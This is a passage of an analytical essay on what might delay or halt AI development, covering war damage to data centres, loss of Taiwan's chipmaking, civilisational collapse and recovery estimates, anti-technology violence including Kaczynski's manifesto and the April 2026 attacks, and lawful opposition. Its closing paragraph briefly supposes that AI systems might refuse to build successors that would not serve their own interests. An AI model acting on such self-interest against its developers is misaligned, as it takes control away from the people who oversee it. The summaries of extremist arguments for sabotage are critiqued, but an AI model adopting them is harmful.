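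The damage lasted much longer than AWS first expected. In the spring the company estimated that repairs would take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) also reports that water from fire suppression had made some of the damage worse. AWS said it would provide another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

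The strikes did much less harm to most customers than to the buildings. After the first strikes, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most had done so before Bahrain went offline. They could move because AWS had working data centres elsewhere, which would not be true after a global collapse.

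The strikes probably had little direct effect on frontier AI, since the leading developers train their models mainly in the United States. They may have had more effect on plans for new data centres. In May 2025 the UAE celebrated OpenAI's decision to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre complex. More than a year later nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, and officials were hinting at underground data centres, which would cost more. The war may not be the only reason for the delay, because projects of this size often stall.

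A hit on a large American training site would do more harm. The developer would lose the chips there, and any training in progress would stop. But developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they could resume from the latest copy if it was stored at another site. They can also build quickly when chips are available. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. The loss of one region would probably set a developer back by a few months to a year. The field would lose less time, because the developer's competitors would keep working.

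### Loss of Taiwan's chips

That estimate depends on a supply of new chips. China could cut off that supply by invading or blockading Taiwan, and a severe epidemic could do so by keeping workers out of the island's factories. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main fuel for electricity, so a blockade could stop production even if the factories were undamaged.

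A brief stoppage in chip production would hardly affect AI development. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had over 70 per cent of its equipment working again within ten hours. If production stopped for years, developers would still have the chips they already owned. They could shift some from serving customers to research, and buy others from companies that needed them less.

Those chips would wear out slowly. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed nearly 60 per cent of them to the chips. At that rate about a tenth of the chips would develop a fault each year. Many faults need only a restart, so that rate probably overstates permanent failures. Even if a tenth failed permanently each year, half would still work after six and a half years.

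Growth in computing power would stop much sooner. The computing power available for AI has been roughly doubling every year, so each year's new chips add about as much as all the earlier ones combined. If nine-tenths of the new supply disappeared and a tenth of the existing chips failed each year, the remaining suppliers would add about as much as the failures removed, and the total would stay level. After four years it would be a sixteenth of what it would otherwise have been, so the field would be four years behind in computing power. AI capabilities would be less far behind, since researchers would keep finding methods that need less computing.

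Building a replacement factory also takes about four years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That factory, Samsung's in South Korea and Intel's in the United States could still make advanced chips, but engineers would need a year or more to adapt Nvidia's designs to another company's process. ASML makes only about fifty EUV machines a year, so replacing 150 lost machines would take three years even if no other customer received one. Many of the people who best know how to run such factories would also be in Taiwan.

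A delay of roughly three to eight years therefore seems likely. It would be longer if the war reached South Korea, which makes most memory chips, or Japan, which makes most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use.

### War and the pace of research

A war over Taiwan might also make governments want AI more. The early history of computing partly supports Kurzweil's view that war, if anything, speeds technology up. His chart includes a relay-based machine that codebreakers used against the German Enigma cipher. British engineers then built Colossus, an electronic machine that was first used against another German cipher in early 1944. The American army paid for ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables faster. Without the war, nobody would have funded these machines so generously or so soon.

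The same war held computing back elsewhere. Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a programmable computer, in Berlin in 1941, and Allied bombs destroyed it in 1943. He moved its successor out of the city in 1945, but it did not enter regular service until 1950, in Zurich. Even Britain lost some of its advantage through secrecy. The government dismantled most of its Colossus machines after the war and hid their existence until the 1970s, so their designers could not build on them openly.

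Covid-19 vaccines are a more recent example of emergency research. Governments paid for large trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so companies could overlap steps that they normally take one after another. But scientists had already worked on messenger RNA for decades and on other coronaviruses since SARS, and hospitals, universities and suppliers kept operating. Many laboratories that studied other subjects closed for months. Emergency money can evidently shorten the last stages of research that is nearly ready, but it is less clear that it would help with a problem nobody yet knows how to solve.

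Research has suffered most where it lost its people. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents, and the University of Göttingen, then perhaps the world's leading centre for mathematics, lost Emmy Noether, Richard Courant and Hermann Weyl. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared German and Austrian science departments and found that losing scientists reduced their output for decades, whereas bomb damage to their buildings had a smaller effect that soon faded. In Russia, where the laboratories remained but the state could not pay their staff, the number of researchers fell by more than half between 1990 and 2000.

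Kurzweil's claim thus holds for countries that had safe laboratories, money and a reason to hurry. A limited war that left the United States and China intact could speed up their AI programmes, once they had replaced any lost chips. A deadly epidemic would be more like the German and Russian cases. It could kill or scatter specialists while leaving data centres undamaged, and on Waldinger's evidence, losing specialists would do more lasting harm than bombing.

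### A global collapse

In a 2020 study of whether a collapse would soon lead to human extinction, Luisa Rodriguez defines a civilisational collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Frontier AI would stop within days of such a failure, because most data centres keep only enough backup diesel for one to several days and nobody would deliver more.

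She doubts that even a pandemic that killed half of humanity would have this effect. Four billion people would be left, with roads and power stations undamaged, and she expects them to keep critical systems working in at least some places. Most of the experts she consulted agreed. Among the dissenters was Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation. Pessimists like him point out that modern supply chains save money by having little spare capacity. One expert told Rodriguez of a hypothesis that the economy would collapse if 40 per cent of people had died or were not working, but she could not find it in writing.

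AI development is more fragile than the systems in her definition. For example, if power and farming survived only in Australia and Argentina, most people there could live fairly normally. But neither country can make advanced chips, so both would have to rely on the chips they already owned and whatever they could salvage abroad. To rebuild the industry, a much smaller population would have to recreate the work of thousands of specialised suppliers. A partial collapse could therefore halt frontier AI development for a generation or more without ending industrial civilisation.

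### What survivors would inherit

Survivors would have plenty of information about AI. Researchers have published the main methods, and in 2020 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stored a copy of its public projects on film in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. Trained models would survive too. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Thousands of people have downloaded models with about 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive.

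Running such a model takes fairly little electricity. A server with eight advanced chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which a small water turbine could supply. Training a frontier model takes far more, since 100,000 chips need about 150 megawatts. Survivors might therefore use an old model many decades before they could train a better one. The old model could help them rebuild by answering questions about chemistry or metalwork, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that novices would still struggle with the practical work.

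Survivors would also have to act before the equipment decayed. Flash drives can lose data after a few years without power, and the moving parts of hard disks seize up. Magnetic tape lasts about thirty years in a cool, dry place, but reading it requires a working tape drive. A chip in storage might outlast the fans, capacitors and power supplies around it. After a century, people would probably have books and film but no working computers.

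Much of what people need to know to run a factory isn't in books. In the 2000s American engineers had to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. The old plant no longer existed, most of its staff had retired and the records were incomplete. The engineers built a new plant and followed the original process, but the product was not good enough. They eventually discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which the first workers had never realised. They had the advantage of working in a rich, stable country with some of the old staff still alive. Restarting chipmaking after a collapse would probably be harder, because it involves hundreds of steps and companies keep many of the details secret.

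In a later draft on whether collapse would lead to lasting stagnation, Rodriguez notes that people largely lost the ability to make concrete after the Romans and did not recover it until 1824, though they could still examine the Pantheon. She thinks books would make the next loss less severe. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and roughly 80,000 of them are in very dry countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She expects survivors to relearn germ theory, crop rotation and basic physics from books, but concedes that tacit knowledge, on which advanced chipmaking depends heavily, would be harder to recover.

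### Estimates of the time to recover

Few people have studied recovery in detail. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. Her work is the main source of numbers. However, she wrote her draft on stagnation in 2019 and 2020, published it more than two years later, and warns that parts of it are probably substantially wrong.

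She considers it unlikely that everyone would die. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. This holds only if the groups' fates are independent, but a changed climate or a lingering pathogen could threaten all of them together. She estimates that extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

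To estimate how long survivors would take to rebuild, she first estimates how long industrialisation would take without any help from the old civilisation. Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period, so she expects it to return quickly. But the industrial revolution happened only once, perhaps because the conditions for it are rare or because British inventions spread before anyone else had time to make their own. She assumes a constant yearly chance of industrialisation, with an average wait of 10,000 years and a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain was very lucky, the average wait would be 90,000 years.

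She then estimates how much each thing survivors inherit would change the pace.

| What survivors inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover equipment, with fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

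The low figures multiply to about 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing the average waits by these numbers produces her estimates of 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the worse one.

Most of the improvement comes from institutions, the factor she found hardest to judge. Without that factor, the better case becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. She argues that many modern institutions must be durable because their roots go back centuries. But most of those institutions lasted because people kept using them. Property rights and honest courts might not survive several generations of hunger in scattered villages, even if the survivors could read about them.

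Rodriguez also estimates the chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster wiped it out. Her figures match a simple model in which extinction and recovery each have a constant yearly chance. If extinction would take *E* years on average and recovery *T* years, recovery comes first with probability *E*/(*E* + *T*). The record of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural extinction risk of at most about one in 870,000 a year. With *T* at 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is then 870,000/900,000, or 97 per cent, and with *T* at about 100 years it is 99.99 per cent. If the yearly risk were one in 14,000, close to the highest risk consistent with the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, her pessimistic range for the chance of recovery would be 32 to 93 per cent.

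These odds leave out dangers that people create, including any engineered pathogen that caused the collapse and was still circulating. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. AI would also take longer to return than these recovery times suggest, because they only cover the return of industry. Nearly two centuries originally separated steam-powered factories from the microprocessor. Survivors who knew what was possible might close that gap faster, but they would first need enough people and wealth to support specialised industries.

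### Optimists, doubters and the problem of coal

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *What We Owe The Future* (2022), is also fairly optimistic about recovery. According to a video summary by A Happier World, even if 99 per cent of people died, the remaining 80 million would probably recover, though it might take centuries. They would have tools, buildings and written knowledge, and some of them would be engineers or farmers. The world had about as many people in 2500 BC, without any of those advantages.

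The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* include a good objection to this comparison from the researcher Matthew van der Merwe. A child who weighs twenty kilograms may be healthy, but an adult whose weight fell that low would die. Similarly, a society that had shrunk to 80 million people might be much worse off than one that had grown to that size. The notes also give one example of fast recovery and one of slow recovery. Hiroshima had more people in 1955 than before the atomic bomb, but it was part of a country that could help it rebuild. The city of Rome had about a million people in AD 200 and did not pass that number again until the 1930s.

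Haydn Belfield wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on the video, he says he concluded that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world. This matters for AI too, because a recovered society might be able to build it, but its rulers might forbid it or want it for surveillance. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Seth Baum and colleagues, 2019) similarly treats extinction, a lasting fall to a simpler way of life and full recovery as separate possibilities.

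The main material worry is fuel. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and miners around the world have since dug up much of the easily reached supply. MacAskill (2022) knew of only one other detailed treatment of recovery, a 2015 essay by Dartnell, which concluded that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult. Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains for at least one attempt. In 2018 a single surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's entire output in 1850.

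Charcoal is the usual substitute for coal, but the forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* questions whether it could replace it. A rough calculation suggests that it could at first. If a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, and a quarter of that weight becomes charcoal, matching Britain's coal output in 1850 would take about 36 million hectares. That is one and a half times the area of Great Britain but less than 1 per cent of the world's forests. Moving so much bulky fuel to factories without railways would be harder than growing the wood. Modern energy use is also far above Britain's in 1850, so survivors would need hydropower, wind or solar power before they could run a large chip industry.

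### What a permanent halt would require

Losing Taiwan's chips would delay AI by years, and a global collapse would probably delay it by several generations at least. Even Rodriguez's most pessimistic range ends in recovery after 33,000 years. AI development would halt permanently only if something kept every later society from reaching the same point.

Extinction would prevent a recovery. A collapse could also leave the Earth permanently harder to live on, which is why Rodriguez now worries more about the climate. Or civilisation could recover and collapse repeatedly. She thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure about many times. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* makes the related point that each civilisation uses up resources the next one needs.

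A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose survivors have a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding after any collapse, and each rebuilt civilisation has an even chance of developing transformative AI before it collapses again. The chance of eventually developing it is then 0.45/(1 − 0.45), or about 82 per cent. If depletion lowers the chance of rebuilding to 60 per cent after the second collapse, 30 per cent after the third and zero after that, the total falls to about 60 per cent. A single collapse with good prospects of recovery is therefore much less likely to prevent transformative AI than repeated collapses are.

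Survivors might also refuse to rebuild, though Rodriguez considers this implausible. Every group would have to reject technology for centuries, even though any group that adopted it would gain an advantage. Enforcing the refusal worldwide would itself require advanced weapons and surveillance. But her argument is about rejecting technology in general. People who blamed AI for the catastrophe could give up large computers and keep electricity, antibiotics and tractors, which would be a much smaller sacrifice. They would still have to persuade or coerce everyone else, as would anyone who tried to stop AI today.

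## Violence against technology and its makers

A few people have tried to stop technology by force. Most attacked targets that seemed to represent the industrial system as a whole, and AI has become a common target only in the last few years. None has noticeably slowed computing. However, violent campaigns have helped stop particular projects in nuclear power and animal research, and AI could be vulnerable to some of the same methods.

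### Kaczynski's argument for collapse

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who resigned from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between May 1978 and April 1995 he posted or planted sixteen bombs, which killed a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and the president of a forestry association, and injured 23 other people. In 1995 he offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper published his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and the Washington Post published it that September. His brother recognised the ideas and alerted the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He died in prison in 2023.

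The argument of the manifesto has roughly five steps:

1. People need goals that take real effort and that they can reach through their own decisions. Kaczynski calls this the "power process".
2. Industrial society makes survival easy and leaves most other important matters to distant organisations. People feel helpless, and fill their time with substitutes such as careers and hobbies.
3. Reform cannot fix this, because the parts of the system depend on one another and each new technology looks attractive by itself. The first motorists could choose whether to drive, but cities then spread out until most people had to.
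4. A breakdown of the system would kill many people, but it would kill even more if the system had grown larger first. If a breakdown is going to happen, it should happen soon.
5. Revolutionaries should therefore weaken the system, wait for a crisis and destroy it worldwide. They should wreck the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody can rebuild.

Kaczynski's later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), bases its argument less on psychology than on competition. He argues that companies, states and other organisations that seek short-term power tend to defeat those that hold back. Fast transport and communications let a few of them compete across the planet, and he expects them to ruin it before any of them dares to stop. He also advises revolutionaries to choose a single, simple objective whose results nobody could reverse.

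The claim that reform is impossible is too strong. Governments took lead out of petrol and ozone-destroying gases out of refrigerators, and people kept their cars and refrigerators. Kaczynski could reply that these bans took little power from anyone, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might fall behind its rivals. That argument is better, but it only shows that a ban on AI would be difficult.

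The fourth step works only if a collapse is coming anyway. If it isn't, anyone who causes one kills people who would otherwise have lived. Even if a collapse is likely, people might have time to store food or strengthen power grids before it happens, so a later collapse would not have to be worse.

The argument from competition also counts against Kaczynski's remedy. As Rodriguez noted, survivors who took up machinery again would have an advantage over those who refused. Kaczynski saw part of this problem. He thought that technologies requiring large organisations would take centuries to recover, and that there was no use worrying about what might happen in 500 or 1,000 years. By his own account, a successful revolution might only delay industrial technology, including AI.

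Ted Kaczynski's bombs had little to do with his plan to bring down the industrial system. He believed that revolutionaries could not do this until the system was already in serious trouble, which it was not in 1978, when his bombings began, or in 1995, when they ended. In his manifesto he wrote that he killed people to get publicity. He got it, and extremists of several kinds still admire him, but the publicity also led to his arrest.

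### Eco-extremists and anarchists

Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials) appeared in Mexico in 2011. That August, one of its parcel bombs injured two professors at a technical university near Mexico City. The group at first borrowed ideas from Kaczynski but soon gave up his hope of revolution. It came to see its attacks as revenge on behalf of wild nature, and so had no real plan for stopping technology.

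*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that ITS has claimed 48 attacks and seems to have become less active in recent years. It also says that ITS killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011. ITS did claim to have killed a researcher that year, but its claims are poor evidence. In 2017, for example, it claimed to have killed a young woman on a university campus in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of killing her.

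Anarchists have attacked computing, nuclear and nanotechnology targets in Europe for more than forty years. In the early 1980s a French group called CLODO set fires and planted bombs at computer companies around Toulouse. In 2010 Swiss police arrested three people on their way to attack a nanotechnology laboratory that IBM was building near Zurich, and the laboratory opened the following year. In 2012 members of Italy's Informal Anarchist Federation shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of a nuclear engineering company, in the leg.

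More recent anarchist attacks have mostly damaged infrastructure. The Vulkangruppe, a German network, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, by Lubrano's count. In March 2024 it cut the power to Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, stopping production for several days. In January 2026 it claimed an attack on power cables that left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin without electricity, and gave the power consumption of AI data centres as one reason. Two months earlier, an anarchist cell had set fire to the construction site of an AI campus in Meudon, near Paris, and accused the owner, Equinix, of complicity in surveillance and in the war in Gaza.

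Lubrano distinguishes attacks on people from attacks on infrastructure because the attackers expect different results. A group that shoots an executive hopes others will copy it, while one that burns power cables hopes to disable something the whole system needs, and perhaps to bring the system's collapse closer. So far these attacks have caused blackouts lasting days, which is far short of collapse.

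### Grievances and the accountability gap

*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes anti-technology extremism as a flexible set of ideas whose ultimate aim is to eradicate technology. Its followers tend to see technology as a single "mega-machine" that threatens people's security in three ways. The threat can be material, when machines take jobs or make a few people very rich. It can be ontological, affecting what people are, for example when they feel that their work and choices no longer mean anything. It can also be existential, when people believe technology will destroy nature or the human species. AI raises all three fears, which helps explain why it has become a prominent target.

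These ideas have spread most in three milieus.

| Milieu | Main objection to technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchism | It lets states and a technical elite control everyone else | Vulkangruppe |
| Eco-extremism | Civilisation is destroying wild nature | ITS |
| Eco-fascism | Industrial society is destroying a race or nation and its land | Attacks on 5G masts, in Lubrano's view |

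The last example is doubtful. In 2020 arsonists damaged about 90 phone masts in Britain, and many of their supporters believed a rumour that 5G signals spread covid-19, which a person can believe without being a fascist. Lubrano warns that nobody has built a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks and that researchers have often classified them under other headings, so it is hard to tell whether such violence is increasing or analysts have only started to notice it.

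Veilleux-Lepage, the Canadian scholar who reviewed the chatbot cases, adds an "accountability gap" to this account. An algorithm may refuse a sick person's benefits claim because of choices programmers made months earlier, without knowing the claimant existed. The claimant is harmed but cannot easily find anyone who decided to harm them. Veilleux-Lepage thinks the resulting anger shifts to visible people and buildings, such as executives, researchers, local officials and data centres. The danger grows when technology changes faster than courts and legislatures can respond, because people then conclude that lawful complaint is useless.

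He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and very few have attacked anyone. The accountability gap is meant to describe conditions in which violence becomes possible, so it can't be used to predict who will be violent. It also doesn't fit his two leading examples from April 2026 well. A man who believes that particular executives are building a machine that will kill everyone already has somebody to blame, and a resident angry about a data centre knows which councillor supported it. The idea seems more useful for cases that have not happened yet, such as an attack by a parent whose child died after using a chatbot.

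Veilleux-Lepage also expects attackers to switch to easier targets as executives hire guards. He told the Miami Herald that local officials are far more exposed than chief executives because they have public addresses and no security detail. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reported in a May briefing that most violent rhetoric about AI threatens data centres, but that it often targets local officials too.

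### The attacks of April 2026

At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody fired into the home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. According to Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026), the attacker fired about 13 rounds, though Gibson put the number at 15 or more. He found a note reading "No Data Centers" at his door. Five days before the shooting, a city commission had approved the rezoning for a $500 million data centre in his district, which he supported and many residents opposed.

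Wu reported in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" but gave no details of a suspect or motive. The April news reports name no suspect, and the case's current status is unclear. The note and the timing make the data centre the obvious explanation, but no court has considered the evidence.

The other attack, in which nobody was injured, took place in San Francisco on 10 April. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about four in the morning and set fire to an outside gate. They allege that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI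 CEO's home* (2026) reports that the police found him with kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama faces 19 years to life in prison on state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. He also faces federal charges over the device. A federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, although none of the reported charges is specifically for terrorism. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer said in July that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date of his preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

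Investigators have also considered whether he had help. In June, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, they were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Two days after the fire, somebody fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. That offence involves carelessness, so counting the incident as an attack on AI would require further evidence.

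Cases from the previous year are no easier to classify. In the spring of 2025 anarchists called for attacks on Tesla, and arsonists struck dealerships in several European cities. But many people were angry with Elon Musk at the time because of his work for the US government. Williams (2026) reports in *Oregon man pleads guilty in Tesla firebombing that damaged 7 vehicles* that a man pleaded guilty in December 2026 to attempted arson over the January 2025 firebombing of a Tesla dealership in Salem, Oregon. His plea does not establish that he was hostile to technology.

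The alleged motive in the Altman case differs from Kaczynski's. Kaczynski wanted industrial society to end, whereas a person who fears extinction from AI may want society to survive. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* argues that almost any act can seem justified to someone who sincerely believes that a technology will end the species. It adds that few people hold this belief strongly enough to kill for it, but those who do are hard to deter.

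Even someone certain that AI will kill everyone would need a reason to think an attack would reduce the danger, and there is good evidence that removing Altman would not. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, where they could have continued the same work, and the board reinstated him. OpenAI's competitors would also have kept developing AI.

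On the public evidence, the Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks have no connection with each other or with the European anarchists. It is too early to call these incidents a movement. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* makes the same point, and warns against treating the attacks as evidence that anti-AI feeling in general is dangerous. McCabe's CSIS analysis, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), considers the question through the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

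### What violence has achieved

Terrorists rarely achieve their aims. In a 2006 study of 28 groups, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that they had achieved about 7 per cent of their 42 policy aims. However, most of these groups wanted territory or a change of government, which are much larger aims than stopping one laboratory or power station.

The clearest success was the campaign by the Basque separatist group ETA against a nuclear plant at Lemóniz, in the Basque Country. A Spanish company had been building reactors there since 1972, despite large peaceful protests. ETA killed three workers with bombs, then murdered the plant's chief engineer in 1981 and his successor in 1982. Work stopped, and the reactors never opened. ETA had advantages that Kaczynski lacked, including an experienced organisation, considerable local support and a single site to concentrate on. Even so, it stopped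 only one project, and Spain went on generating nuclear power elsewhere.

In 1982 attackers fired rockets at the unfinished Superphénix reactor in France, but the damage was slight and the reactor started up three years later. Opponents achieved more through an election. In 1997 a new coalition government that included the Greens decided to close the reactor after years of technical trouble.

Machine-breaking in England also had mixed results. The Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames within three months of starting their campaign in 1811, but Parliament responded with troops and the death penalty, and mechanisation continued. Farm labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 were more successful, since farmers in the affected counties were slower to adopt the machines afterwards. When labour was cheap, a farmer lost little by doing without a threshing machine. A company or government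 that expects AI to bring it enormous wealth or military power would expect to lose much more by doing without it.

Campaigns against animal research are probably the best comparison for AI, because the activists targeted scientists and suppliers as well as buildings. The table lists some of the results. Lawful protesters also took part in several of these campaigns, so intimidation alone does not explain the results.

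| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British testing company, from 1999 | It lost its bank and insurer and attackers beat its managing director, but it survived |
| A planned primate laboratory at Cambridge | The university cancelled it in 2004, partly because of security costs |
| A biomedical laboratory at Oxford | The builder withdrew in 2004 and work stopped for about 16 months, but the laboratory opened in 2008 |
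| Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist in Los Angeles | He gave up research on primates in 2006 after harassment at his home |
| A guinea-pig farm in Staffordshire | Its owners stopped breeding the animals after activists stole a relative's body from her grave |

These results suggest that intimidation works best on individuals and small businesses, less well on large institutions, and hardly at all on a whole field. The number of scientific procedures on animals in Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to 4.1 million in 2013, largely because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice. Huntingdon survived partly because the British government arranged banking and insurance for it when private companies would not. Governments that regard AI as strategically important would probably do at least as much for an AI company.

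AI does share one weakness with Huntingdon, its dependence on a few suppliers. But a chipmaker worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford far more protection than a family farm. Individual researchers are more exposed. A campaign against them might persuade some to leave the field, and their employers would then have to replace people with rare skills. Researchers do not seem to have left in large numbers after the attacks in April.

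Even a determined campaign against scientists may not stop their work. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, probably on Israel's behalf, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. A group of anarchists would have far fewer resources than a state.

Security can be a burden on small projects. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer and colleagues found that Swiss researchers who tested genetically modified crops outdoors had to spend an extra 78 cents on security for every euro they spent on research, mainly because activists might destroy the plants. The cost is proportionately much lower for a large AI company. SpaceX paid Musk's private security firm $4 million last year, twice as much as two years earlier, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre planned for Indianapolis.

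Tesla put its losses from the sabotage at Grünheide at several hundred million euros, but the attack did not stop the local council from approving a plan to enlarge the factory site two months later. Gibson has likewise said that the shooting would not deter him.

Public sympathy is harder to judge. Some people online praised the attack on Altman. After the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in New York in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41 per cent of voters under 30 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable, compared with 17 per cent of all voters. These figures are disturbing, but telling a pollster that a killing was acceptable is very different from helping a killer. Experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme tactics, including those of animal-rights activists, tend to reduce support for a movement. An attack on an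 AI company could therefore discredit the people calling for a lawful halt and make one less likely.

### Policing without punishing critics

Organisations that campaign against dangerous AI condemned the attack on Altman. One of them, PauseAI, said that Moreno-Gama had posted about 34 messages on its online forum over roughly two years. No message explicitly called for violence, although the group had flagged one as ambiguous, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Police who read every such forum would find thousands of law-abiding people who worry about extinction.

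Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both warn against treating peaceful critics as a security threat. If the authorities spy on them or dismiss them as extremists, some may conclude that lawful protest is pointless, and recruiters would have an example of state repression to cite. Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that technology executives too often see regulation as a concession to extremists. The same worry arose in May 2026, when US law-enforcement agencies began warning about anti-technology extremism. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) notes the implications for civil liberties.

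Some historical evidence supports this warning. In 1977 French police used grenades against a large demonstration at the Superphénix site, killing one protester and wounding about a hundred. Some opponents turned to sabotage in the following years, and the rocket attack came less than five years later. No one can know how many of them would have done so anyway. In Britain, undercover officers spent decades spying on political groups, many of them peaceful, and the resulting scandal damaged trust in the police.

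But waiting is risky too. Lubrano wants governments to contain the violent fringe before it becomes more organised, protect likely targets, and make power grids less dependent on single cables or substations. British policing of animal-rights extremism supports the case for acting early. The campaign against Huntingdon ran for years before Parliament passed a law in 2005 against intimidating the suppliers of animal laboratories. Police arrested the campaign's leaders in 2007, courts later gave several of them long prison sentences, and attacks fell sharply. Lawful groups continued to campaign against animal experiments.

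The British police could do this because they had evidence of particular crimes, such as blackmail. Someone who acts alone and tells nobody is harder to find. The FBI searched for Kaczynski for seventeen years and identified him only when his brother came forward. Friends, relatives and fellow campaigners are often the first to notice when someone starts talking about killing, and they are more likely to call the police if they don't expect to become suspects themselves.

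## Lawful opposition and government limits on a technology

Laws, regulators and professional disapproval have stopped more technologies than bombings have. Italy has had no working nuclear power station since 1990, and no one has credibly claimed to have cloned a human being. But most such limits have applied in only one country or lasted only a few decades. A limit on AI would have to be stricter, because a single project anywhere could restart the research.

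### Disinclination and the competition argument

Chalmers ranks unwillingness and active prevention as the most likely obstacles to a singularity, but he doesn't offer much evidence for this ranking. He relies mainly on finding other obstacles less convincing. He sees little reason to think human intelligence is near an upper limit, and he expects energy supplies to last through many generations of machines.

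A refusal could come before human-level AI, before AI more intelligent than any human, or before superintelligence. In the two later cases, the machines might refuse, because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw that a successor would not serve their interests. Only a refusal before human-level AI would clearly prevent transformative AI, since human-level AI would probably already meet Karnofsky's tests for it.

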